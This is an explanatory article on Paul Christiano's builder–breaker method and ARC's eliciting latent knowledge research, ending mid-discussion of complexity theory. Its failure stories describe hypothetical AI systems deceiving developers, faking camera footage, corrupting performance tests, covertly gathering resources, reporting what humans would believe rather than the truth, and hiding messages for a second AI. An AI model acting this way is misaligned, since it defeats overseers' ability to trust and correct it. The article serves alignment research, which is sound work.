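# The builder–breaker method of Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center

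## What is the builder–breaker method, and why does it aim at the worst case?

The builder–breaker method is a way to research AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. A builder proposes a method for training an AI. A breaker then describes a plausible case in which that method yields an AI that deceives its developers and resists correction. The builder repairs the proposal or drops it, and the breaker tries again. One researcher can play both roles, and the work happens mostly at a whiteboard, before anyone trains a model.

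Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, developed the method. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation's 2026 announcement of his appointment to its board. There he contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs they rate highly. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and his website lists him as its current executive director. ARC also started ARC Evals, which later became the separate organisation METR, according to METR's page on Christiano. "ARC" here means the theory group.

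Christiano described his way of working in *My research methodology* (2021). The names "builder" and "breaker" appear in ARC's first technical report, which is about eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows). ARC recommended that report as the clearest guide to its methodology.

The method responds to the fact that developers do not write the program that a finished neural network runs. A neural network is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose training examples and an objective, which is a numerical score for the network's outputs. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the score. Two networks can score equally well on every training example and still behave differently in a situation that training never covered, so a good score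 does not show how a network will behave there.

On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. His method targets a narrower and more severe kind of misalignment. *My research methodology* calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. The term does not cover an AI that merely misreads a request or writes a faulty program.

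### The moves of the game

The method starts from an unaligned benchmark, which is an ordinary training method without safety measures that a developer might use to get the most capable system. A proposed safer method is competitive if it costs only a little more than the benchmark and performs only a little worse. Christiano told Filan that he was "really scared" of a world in which aligned systems could not compete economically with unaligned ones. He said other researchers worried less because they expected people to accept a somewhat slower or dumber AI rather than risk destroying the world.

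The breaker therefore has two ways to win. A proposal falls as soon as anyone can tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or in which it is uncompetitive. What happens next depends on the state of play, and *My research methodology* goes through the possibilities:

1. If a whole class of methods has no failure story yet, look for one that would sink the entire class.
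2. If no such story turns up, specify the method in more detail. A vague proposal is hard to attack, and failures get easier to see as it becomes concrete.
3. If every current method looks doomed, use the failure stories as a guide to designing a new one.
4. If no new method comes to mind, go back to the failure stories and fill in their details, to see whether they contradict themselves or anything known about the world. A contradiction may reveal an assumption that makes alignment possible. The researcher then states that assumption openly and throws out the stories that violate it.
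5. If the stories hold up and there is still nothing new to try, combine them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible.

One assumption of the kind in step 4 is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. This is roughly the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, people with aligned AI could use a comparable one for their own ends.

Christiano would accept either of two outcomes. In the better one, the builder has a precise algorithm and nobody can tell a failure story about it. Developers should then implement it and see how it behaves, and he expected that applied work to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work. Part of it would be running experiments to measure whether aligned training costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the benchmark, which matters a great deal and can't be determined any other way. The other outcome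 is a clear hard case, a simple situation in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable, together with some explanation of what causes it.

### Human feedback and iterated amplification

In the first of his three examples, Christiano looks for a way the benchmark itself could fail. An AI observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. One network learns to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second network learns to predict the ratings. In use, the AI searches for plans whose predicted videos would earn high ratings.

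Suppose the predictive network becomes better than the human raters at predicting what a plan will do. Some plans will then gain influence in ways that the network predicts accurately but no human could spot in a video. An AI with enough influence can tamper with the cameras to fake what they show. Because a faked video can look much better than a video of any real outcome, a search for the best-looking video will settle on a plan that covertly gathers resources and fakes the video.

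Christiano thought this pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. He rejected the method anyway, because he saw no contradiction between the story and anything he knew, even after adding detail to check. For example, the AI might choose configuration files with security holes that people cannot recognise, and send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If the task is to design a computing cluster, the AI could corrupt the tests that measure the cluster's performance.

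An obvious fix is to help the raters. In iterated amplification, people work with AI assistants that split hard questions into easier ones and point out consequences the raters missed. Together they train a stronger assistant, and the cycle repeats. AI safety via debate, in which AIs argue about the right answer, is a related scheme. Christiano gave Filan what he called a crude upper bound on all such schemes, which is that they can only train an AI to do things that break down into pieces a person could do alone. Much of what a network learns from data does not break down this way. For example, nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by answering a chain of simpler questions, because someone has to go and look.

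The breaker builds on this gap. In the story, an AI learns from a huge amount of video. Gradient descent searches through many possible models of physics and keeps a good one. This model also predicts events off screen, such as what code a computer is running, and those predictions are valuable and have no close substitute. But the search that found the model was far more complex than anything the finished AI can carry out while answering a question, and its intermediate results are too numerous to store in the AI's weights, so the assistants cannot rebuild the case for the model piece by piece. Developers who refuse to use the model are uncompetitive, but using it brings back the first problem. A plan may rely on computers out of view that will later hack the cameras, and the raters cannot access what the model predicts about those computers.

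### Imitative generalization

Christiano's third example, imitative generalization, is an attempt to put the network's knowledge into a form that people can use. He described it to Filan as a search for a reference manual. Ordinary training adjusts a network until it predicts the data well, whereas this search adjusts a manual until *people* who trust it predict the data well. The manual could include many facts that nobody could work out from scratch, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. With luck, people using it could then answer questions that the data never covered, including whether someone has hacked the camera.

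Predicting well is only half of what the search looks for, since the people must also find the manual believable. In the notation of probability, the score of a manual Z on a dataset D is

score(Z) = log P(Z) + log P(D | Z)

where P(Z) is how plausible people find the manual on its face, and P(D | Z) is the probability that people who take it as true would give to the data.

The breaker's story in *My research methodology* depends on how these two terms interact. Suppose the best manual, Z, describes the world as atoms, gives rules for how they move, and includes an easy recipe for reading the dataset straight off the simulated atoms, perhaps by finding the bits in a simulated computer. Its predictions are excellent, but it contains nothing about people or hacked cameras. Now suppose the manual gains a chapter H explaining which arrangements of atoms are people and what they are doing. The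 longer manual makes more claims, so it cannot be more plausible than the shorter one: P(Z and H) = P(Z) × P(H | Z) ≤ P(Z). The first term of the score falls, and the second doesn't change, because the atoms already accounted for the data. The search therefore drops chapter H, the one the developers wanted. Christiano told Filan that a human with such a simulation can say where the atoms are but not where the humans are.

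He then looked for flaws in his story and found that it contradicts itself. A computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer, because the simulation would have to track every atom of the machine running it. So the breaker's case fails as told, and the builder's proposal survives for now.

Any real AI has to use shortcuts and high-level concepts for some parts of the world, but those concepts need not be human ones. They could be finer-grained than ours, or simpler but alien. A manual written in them would predict the data. Adding a translation into human terms would again make the manual less plausible without improving its predictions, so the search would again leave it out. Christiano concluded that this version of the failure could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

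One commenter on the post doubted that the story ends in disaster, arguing that people would surely notice that the manual did not let them predict the things they cared about, and would send the AI back to search again. They might well notice, but there is no reason to expect a second search with the same score to return a better manual. Developers who give up on the knowledge altogether are uncompetitive, which also counts as a loss, so the builder needs a different score.

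### What makes a failure story plausible

All three verdicts depend on the word "plausible", which Christiano interprets loosely. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he told the alignment researcher Rohin Shah that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible. He told Filan that a story usually has three parts: a sketch of the code that the trained network might be running, a simple description of the world it runs in, and an assumption about gradient descent that fits current knowledge, such as that it could find the simplest program that reaches a given score. The breaker may choose a very strange world, but a contradiction disqualifies the story. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later essay on the method, states that worst-case reasoning allows any counterexample, however improbable.

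Shah asked why this does not end the game at once, since one story seems to fit every proposal: the designers overlooked some circumstance, the model learned a rule that works everywhere except there, and then the circumstance arose. Christiano agreed that this is roughly where he starts. But he also wants to specify the rule, the circumstance, and why the two together lead the AI to kill people. Often the details clash and he has to backtrack. He admitted that nobody can fill in a billion parameters one by one, so at some point he judges that a story is plausible enough. Shah replied that he could not reproduce those judgments. This is a limitation of the method, because two competent breakers could disagree about whether a proposal has been broken, and the rules would not settle it.

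### Reasons for aiming at the worst case

Most alignment techniques depend on facts that nobody yet knows, such as what networks tend to learn and how that changes as they grow. Worst-case alignment tries to find a method that works whatever those facts turn out to be. This is a much stricter requirement, but *My research methodology* gives three reasons the work might still be easier. Researchers can go through many ideas quickly, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often faster than finding out how it behaves in practice. They can use simple or extreme test cases, since the method has to handle those too. And a method that avoids a wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working on future AI systems that nobody can yet describe.

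Another comment on the post compared the procedure to a standard technique in computer science. The builder wants a method that is safe in every plausible world, but nobody can check every world. So the researcher keeps a short list of worlds that broke earlier methods, finds a method that is safe in all of them, and then looks for a new world that breaks it. If there is one, the researcher adds it to the list. Each step requires finding only one method or one world, which is far more manageable than dealing with every world at once. Programming-language researchers have software that runs such loops. In Christiano's version, people do both searches by hand, and the test for success is the contestable judgment that Shah questioned.

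### Is the task impossible?

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. Many people told him this was far too high, arguing that any algorithm must go badly wrong under some conditions. He conceded that the number came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". His main argument is an analogy with theoretical computer science and mathematics, where he thinks people surprisingly often either solve a problem or see clearly why they can't. If worst-case alignment is that kind of problem, even a failed search for a solution should produce a useful hard case.

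He acknowledges one weakness in the analogy, which is that alignment has no precise problem statement. He replies that cryptography began in a similar way, with researchers telling stories about how someone might learn your secret, and that exact definitions of security came later. This history shows that a field can progress from stories to definitions, but it doesn't show that alignment will.

Christiano also had a strong intuition that egregious misalignment is a strange failure that people should be able to avoid if they knew what they were doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in the comments that it isn't strange, because it is the default result of optimising for almost anything. Christiano changed the wording but kept the point. He replied that if unzipping a malicious file made a computer record your keystrokes and send them to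 a stranger, that would be an extreme failure, even though it could be what happens by default when nobody takes precautions. Good code should rule it out whatever the facts about compression turn out to be.

MIRI also disagrees with Christiano on substance. He told Filan that MIRI's researchers suspect intelligence and goals are inseparable, so that no training method could extract what a capable system knows without also producing an agent with its own aims. He added that critics more pessimistic than him, at MIRI, and more optimistic, at AI companies, expected him to work on the method for years without progress and then give up. He thought he would pretty much know by the end of 2022 whether the work was making progress.

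### Are the imagined models too unrealistic?

Another objection is that no real network will learn to do anything as tidy as the networks in these stories, which simulate physics atom by atom or deduce theorems from a list of axioms. In *My research methodology*, Christiano agrees that real networks will be messier, but argues that powerful ones will probably take steps similar to deduction, to updating on evidence and to modelling physics at some level of detail. A technique that fails on the tidy version is unlikely to work on the messy one, and he knew of no proposal that needs complexity to succeed.

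A bigger and messier network is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but they are less likely to understand every part, and one part they don't understand may be enough for a disaster. The breaker must imagine a highly capable model, so a story doesn't count if it only works because the model is too weak to understand roughly what people want. Christiano thought it more plausible that a technique would work on simple models and fail on complicated ones than the reverse. In that case, the method starts with simple models and moves on to complicated ones.

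This is a good argument for testing proposals on simple models first, but a weaker one for rejecting a proposal. A breaker who may invent any capable model, however odd, will sometimes reject a technique that would have worked on every network anyone trains. Christiano accepts that risk because he hopes for an algorithm simple enough to work in the odd cases too, and he told Filan that he is "pretty lax" about plausibility for this reason. Someone who doubts that such an algorithm exists has much less reason to accept the risk.

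## How did the method fare on eliciting latent knowledge?

Imitative generalization ran into difficulty because a capable model may describe the world in concepts that people do not share. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) treated this difficulty as a separate problem and applied the builder–breaker method to it at length. They called the problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) because the model must report even what people cannot check.

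### A diamond in a vault

The setting is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has a camera and a large array of sensors and actuators that are too complicated for any person to operate well, so the owner builds an AI to do it. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. As in Christiano's earlier benchmark, the AI then carries out the actions whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

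The design also fails in the same way the benchmark did. A complicated plan may swap the diamond for a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the video will look perfect. Extra cameras could catch some of these plans, but ARC did not want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor. ARC also thought it dangerous to run a powerful AI that searches for ways to fool its owner.

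ARC wanted to question the predictor instead. To predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief has tampered with it, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere inside it. So the builder attaches a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An owner who gets the answer "no" can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

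The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything that happens, including some clumsy tampering. They answer questions about what they see, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The builder hopes the reporter will stay honest when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

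To attack this hope, the breaker has to specify how the predictor works inside. In the main test case it uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by arrows. A variable can be anything from "Is the diamond in the room?" to the voltage on a wire, and an arrow means that the second variable depends on the first. Inference means fixing the variables you have observed and working out probabilities for all the others. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, then infers the rest, including the second part of the video. The people who answer the training questions also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables.

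The builder wants a direct translator, which converts the values the predictor inferred into values of the human variables. For example, the predictor might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and picks the matching value.

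The breaker replies with a human simulator, a reporter that works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video and ignores the predictor's other variables.

| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator: "Is it in the room?" | Human simulator: "Is it in the room?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It stays, and people can tell | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No |
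| A thief takes it and the camera shows a perfect fake | No | Yes |

The training questions come only from cases like the first two rows. Both reporters get full marks there, so the score doesn't steer gradient descent towards the honest one. If the people make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher than the honest reporter because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly assumed that people make no mistakes, an assumption that helps the builder.

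### The rules of a round

That exchange was one informal round. A full round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, such as a predictor and a person with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail and looking for contradictions, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

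If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new test case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker also has to show that the model understands the question, that its bad answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The model understands the question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms involved. It is most likely to know that its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place. A quick swap of the diamond for a convincing fake meets all three conditions. If a thief instead replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, the answer is not unambiguously wrong, because people could argue about whether it is still the same diamond.

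These conditions make the game more definite than the loose "plausible" that Shah had questioned, but they still depend on judgment. Charlie Steiner, commenting on ARC's announcement of the report, pointed out that "the same diamond" is partly a fact about how people model the world, so a system under pressure to find loopholes may find the cases where that matters. In the discussion, ARC admitted that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but it was comfortable without one for the time being because it was easy to stick to cases where an algorithm plainly fails. That defence is fair while every proposal plainly fails, but it would be weaker if a proposal failed only in disputed cases.

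### Three attempts at better data

If people's answers cannot distinguish between the two reporters, the builder can look for better answers. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes the labels. The operator considers vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer wrongly answers that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator answers correctly.

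The breaker answers with a better simulator. It still reasons in human terms, but as thoroughly as it can, like an observer who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. It will miss the operator's trick only when the predictor does too, and then the direct translator is also wrong. So again nothing in the training data favours honesty. If the vault's AI later uses a fact about transistors that no human knows, this reporter will report that all is well.

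The builder could then try to teach people about transistors. AI assistants, trained through schemes such as debate or iterated amplification, would do science on people's behalf and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues granted that the assistants would be capable and honest, but the strategy still fails if gradient descent can learn some things with much less computation than it takes to discover and explain them. They compared a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train. Because a solution has to be competitive, it may not be practical to explain everything the predictor knows. They suggested that the builder could reply by proving that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but nobody had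 made that case.

Imitative generalization avoids this drawback by having people adopt the best-predicting model directly. They would use it to operate the vault and label the results. But the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict every pixel of the video and still not know whether anyone had stolen anything. This is an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and concepts a model uses to describe the world.

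The authors did not think that this made the task hopeless. If aliens handed us the code of a simulation that contains us, we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years, even if discovering that code ourselves would have taken tens of thousands. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it. But the authors could not say how people would recognise the right match for every model they might receive, and a naive search could return another human simulator. They were also unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty this problem accounts for, with guesses ranging from 5% to 50%.

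### Five ways to penalise the human simulator

With better data exhausted, the builder turned to the reporter's internal workings. Training would now minimise a sum:

total loss = errors on the training questions + penalty

Neither reporter makes errors, so training selects the one with the smaller penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator than for the other reporter.

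Penalizing complexity may favor a direct translator over a human simulator, but only until the predictor becomes so complex that the translator is the longer of the two. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which has a fixed size, while the translator is more like a dictionary that grows with the predictor. If the predictor describes a room in terms of fundamental fields, the dictionary must lead from fields to atoms, to molecules, to solid objects and finally to people.

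A penalty on computation time relies on a different advantage of the direct translator, which can look up what the predictor has already inferred, while the human simulator has to rerun human reasoning to answer even one question. This advantage also disappears if the predictor is so large that searching its variables is slow, as it would be with 10¹³ of them, and the human inference needed for the training questions is fairly easy. Some inference is certainly hard, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but both reporters may fail on questions like that. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample was weaker than the earlier ones and wrote that it "offers much more hope". They could not rule out a clever set of questions on which direct translation would take less computation.

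The next penalty depends on *when* the predictor works things out. Its final video comes last, after everything that leads up to it. The human simulator needs that video, whereas the direct translator can read earlier variables about the diamond itself. So the builder charges each reporter for how far into the predictor's work it has to look:

penalty = computation behind the predictor's values that it reads + its own computation

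The second term stops a reporter from reading only the initial inputs and redoing the predictor's work without penalty. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips on video much later. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator has to wait for the end of the video to find out whether a person would see the rip, so its penalty is larger.

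The breaker responds with a reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be in the room or that a person will believe it is. People are always right on the training questions, so the shortcut loses no correct answers and sometimes saves computation. But a robber might first tamper with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then steal the diamond later only if the theft can go unnoticed. At the moment of tampering, it is unclear whether the theft will happen, but already clear that no person will suspect one. The bad reporter stops there and says that the diamond is safe, so it receives a smaller penalty than an honest reporter, which must read further to find out whether the theft happens.

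A dictionary also works for only one language, which suggests penalising a reporter that works with many different predictors. A direct translator might, for example, check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give gibberish with any other predictor. A human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with many predictors. However, it can get around the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like, making a quick check before each answer, and giving nonsense answers if the check fails. The memorising takes little space if the predictor is huge but simple to describe, as a simulation of physics might be, because all the atoms obey the same few laws. But a real predictor would also have to describe how the atoms start out, which is far from simple. The authors doubted that this would rescue the strategy but considered the question open.

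The last penalty compares answers across situations. If two thefts are nearly identical and tampering is obvious in only one, a human simulator will report only that one, and the mismatch may expose it. The breaker supposes that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent. The authors suspected that a cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone could determine the truth. They also suspected that in some possible worlds cheating would take little computation, because the amount needed depends mostly on the human model and need not grow with the predictor. They called their argument "very far from watertight".

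The eight strategies therefore did not fail equally badly, although the rules reject them all. Christiano and colleagues had at first thought that the core of the problem was finding any training score that prefers the direct translator. After these rounds they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty, and thought the problem might be a collection of technical problems with particular approaches.

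### The forecasts and the prize

In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change how the problem looked. His co-authors had different views, but as a group they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem or to understanding what makes it difficult.

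ARC then invited outsiders to play the builder. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* it offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any strategy that handled every counterexample described so far. A proposal could win by forcing the breaker to find a new counterexample, even if it did not solve ELK. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC evaluated 30 proposals in the first round and awarded $70,000 for the work of eight people. ARC received 197 proposals in all, according to *ELK prize results*, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored ideas it had already considered.

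The entries fell into families, and one counterexample often defeated a whole family:

| Proposal | How a bad reporter gets round it |
| --- | --- |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | It uses that state like a dice roll to choose among stories that fit the video |
| Look for a hidden model of human behaviour inside the reporter | It contains a scrambled human simulator that nobody can recognise or reuse |
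| Reward answers that help a second AI | It hides messages for the second AI in its answers |
| Require small changes in the world to cause small changes in the answers | It exploits a predictor in which tiny internal changes have large meanings |
| Train reporters for a series of ever stronger predictors | It switches to human simulation when the predictor acquires a new way of predicting |

The most common idea among the prizewinners was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI. The simplest way for the reporter to cheat is to hide messages in its choice of words, and ARC gave only an honourable mention to entries that this could defeat. Better entries removed the wording and required consistent answers. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could hide messages in details that the video does not determine, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.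 ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to entries that forced the breaker to make it.

The continuity idea starts from a robber who takes 1 second to put a screen in front of the camera, then 0.5 seconds on the next attempt, then 0.25. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers hardly change from the ninth attempt, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on sudden switches would catch the human simulator if the predictor always represented similar worlds in similar ways. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change with a large effect, and then the direct translator would be the one that switches suddenly.

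Several of ARC's replies assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor. Nobody had shown that this holds for the networks that developers train. The worst-case rule allows the breaker to assume it, but the defeats that rest on this shared assumption are not independent evidence against honest reporting. ARC itself doubted some of its replies. For example, one family of entries compressed the predictor's state to remove clues about what people would believe, and ARC said it was unclear whether the bad reporter's counter-move was computationally feasible.

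By November 2022 Christiano was describing another approach to the diamond in the vault, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) described most approaches in the ELK report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". The 25% forecast is hard to score because ARC's picture did change within a year, but only because ARC moved to a new approach. It had found neither a solution nor a clean test case that explained why none exists.

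### Where the problem stood in 2026

No proposal has been accepted as a worst-case solution. In June 2026, ARC's homepage described work on understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows, and still referred readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda and methodology.

Other researchers also treat the problem as open. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI that must state its intermediate assumptions in ordinary language and assign each a probability. This could expose whatever the model can put into words. They acknowledge that "ELK is not fully resolved", because a network might hold beliefs that never appear in such statements, and they designed their safety argument not to depend on a full solution.

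*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the direct translator and the human simulator to frame its problem. Its method trains a language model on judgments labelled with the quality of the evaluator who made them, then asks the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This closely resembles a family of prize entries from 2022. ARC objected to those entries that a model may learn what the real labelling process produces at each marked quality, and that nothing would then make it answer truthfully at a quality the process could never reach. The same objection applies to the 2026 method as a worst-case solution, though the method may still help in practice.

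The most formal result is negative. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the one that the model itself considers most probable. They consider an evaluator who gives perfect feedback throughout training but would make mistakes in some situation that training does not cover. They prove that if the training method does not favor any of the models that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator also makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable model will simulate the evaluator.

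This turns the breaker's first move, the human simulator, into a theorem. It does not show that ELK is impossible in general, despite the paper's title. A method that penalizes a reporter's inner workings need not meet the theorem's condition, because the penalty is meant to make training prefer one high-scoring model over another. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This leaves out ontology mismatch, the reason the builder's best attempt at better data failed.

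## What does it show when nobody can find a counterexample?

In 2021 Christiano thought an algorithm with no plausible failure story was still a long way off, and the work on ELK did not produce one. But the method's value depends on what finding one would show.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano hopes at best for persuasive arguments that an algorithm is safe, backed by several years in which people search for a way it could fail and find none. He does not expect a proof. Developers would then implement the algorithm, and their experiments could still reveal unforeseen failures. He thought it more realistic that they would find small mismatches between the world and the theory, and would have to check that none of these led to a failure.

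The commenter Wei Dai asked Christiano what else he would want before letting such a system become potentially superintelligent. Christiano answered that he would want a lot of work before anyone used the algorithm where a failure would be catastrophic. Theorists would prove what they could and show how the system might fail if one of their claims were wrong. Experimenters would attack the system with hostile inputs. They would also make the training procedure as bad as they could within the assumptions of the safety argument, then test the result. Failing to find a counterexample to a method would therefore justify testing it, but would not by itself justify deploying it.

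### When the search can stop

Another commenter listed five standards that researchers might apply to an alignment scheme:

| Standard | Researchers accept the scheme when |
| --- | --- |
| Naive alignment | they can tell a story about how it works |
| Typical-case alignment | they have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't look like the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case alignment | they have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure |
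| Ordinary paranoia | they have tried hard and can't think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | they can also argue, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true, that it won't fail |

The commenter expected many AI labs to settle for naive alignment and the better ones to reach typical-case alignment. He or she took worst-case alignment to be Christiano's standard. Christiano replied that he saw no firm line between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia. He said that as the work goes on, the most plausible remaining failure story should become less and less plausible, until it is obviously absurd.

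Christiano described the security mindset as a later stopping point in the same process. After a long failed search, researchers can ask why every failure story they try breaks down, then try to turn the answer into an argument that no such story exists. If they can't find such an argument, he told another commenter, they should keep working on both sides but start to give applied work more priority. He also expected experiments to increasingly replace theory as the standard rises. Developers might therefore build a method that had survived the search before anyone could explain why.

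### What a failed search is worth

A small calculation shows what the evidence depends on, using numbers invented for illustration. Let p be the chance that a method is sound before anyone looks for flaws, and let d be the chance that the search would find a flaw if there is one. Assume for now that the breaker never rejects a sound method. If the search finds nothing, then

P(sound | no flaw found) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

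Suppose p, the chance that the method is sound before the search, is 10%. If a search that would catch a flaw half the time finds none, that chance rises to about 18%. If the search would catch a flaw nine times in ten, it rises to only about 53%, because flawed methods were much more common to begin with.

More searching helps a great deal if the searches are independent. If ten independent searches each catch half of all flaws and none finds one, the probability that a proposal is sound rises from 10% to 99%. If one team always spots the same half of the possible flaws and misses the rest, its first failed search raises the probability to 18%, and the next nine add nothing. Searches by colleagues who have read the same papers and practised on the same examples will fall somewhere between these two cases. The ELK prizes brought in many outside builders, but ARC judged the entries and supplied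 the counterexamples, so the contest widened the search for proposals more than the search for flaws.

Repairs also weaken the evidence, because a builder who knows the breaker's attacks will adjust a proposal until they stop working. An adjustment that removes the cause of a failure makes the method more likely to be sound, but one that only rules out a particular story of how the method fails leaves the flaw in place and makes it harder to find. If such repairs cut the breaker's chance of catching a remaining flaw from 50% to 10%, surviving another search raises the chance of soundness only from 10% to 11%. A new breaker with different attacks would provide better evidence.

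Christiano's breaker also rejects some sound methods, because a failure story doesn't have to be likely to rule out a method. If one in ten proposed methods is sound, and the breaker rejects nine in ten flawed methods and half of the sound ones, a method that survives has a 36% chance of being sound. That chance would be 53% if the breaker rejected no sound methods.

Nobody has measured how good ARC's searches are, but an exchange with Rohin Shah gives some idea. Shah asked when a failure story is compelling enough to justify switching to a new algorithm. Around 2016, people had suggested that iterated amplification would struggle to translate between two languages using people who each knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later story about knowledge the assistants can't reach was mostly a clearer and more general form of this objection, and asked what had changed.

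Christiano replied that his bar for a plausible story was low, and that he could probably always have told one about amplification. But until mid-2017 he thought that something like it might work without too many big changes, and by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions. He had moved to applied work in 2016. He recalled that people could have foreseen some of the problems, but that so many parts of the scheme might have been faulty that some didn't get enough scrutiny. An important objection therefore existed for at least a year before he gave it full weight. If nobody breaks a proposal for some time, that is only weak evidence that it works, unless people spent that time trying to break it.

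### Lessons from cryptography and complexity theory

Christiano's comparison with early cryptography offers some hope that the search for counterexamples can become more rigorous. Cryptographers started with informal stories about leaked secrets and later developed exact definitions. One was semantic security, which roughly requires that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper with limited computing power no useful information about its contents. Cryptographers could then prove, under stated assumptions, that a scheme met the definition.

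The history of cryptography had made Wei Dai much more pessimistic about alignment, and he asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. Christiano answered that theorists usually find it easy to describe hypothetical attacks on practical systems, and that the weaknesses mostly persist because people don't care much about security. He expected that for almost any system with supposedly provable security, someone with his background could quickly describe attacks that the proof didn't rule out. He proposed testing this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and guessed that people already knew of a material weakness in its security proof. He admitted that he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where the analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

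If Christiano is right that sufficiently paranoid theorists catch most flaws, their failure to find a counterexample would be strong evidence for a proposal. But a breaker in the alignment game has many more chances to miss something than a cryptographer attacking a fully specified protocol, because the breaker also has to guess what a network will learn.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano also concedes that theorists in computer science have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. A theorist might begin with a vague idea, such as a network made of two dense clusters with only two links between them, but could go on to specify every link. Nobody can fully specify a story about the world, because too much is happening in it. Christiano considers this mostly a difference of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole network either, and because he can specify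 some toy failures exactly, down to the order in which a model searches for proofs.

Even with exact definitions, a long failed search can mislead. An example from outside alignment research involves 3-SAT, a puzzle about a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and you satisfy it by putting at least one of them in its named position. The question is whether some setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so ten switches give about a thousand, and a few hundred give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time any method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of switches.

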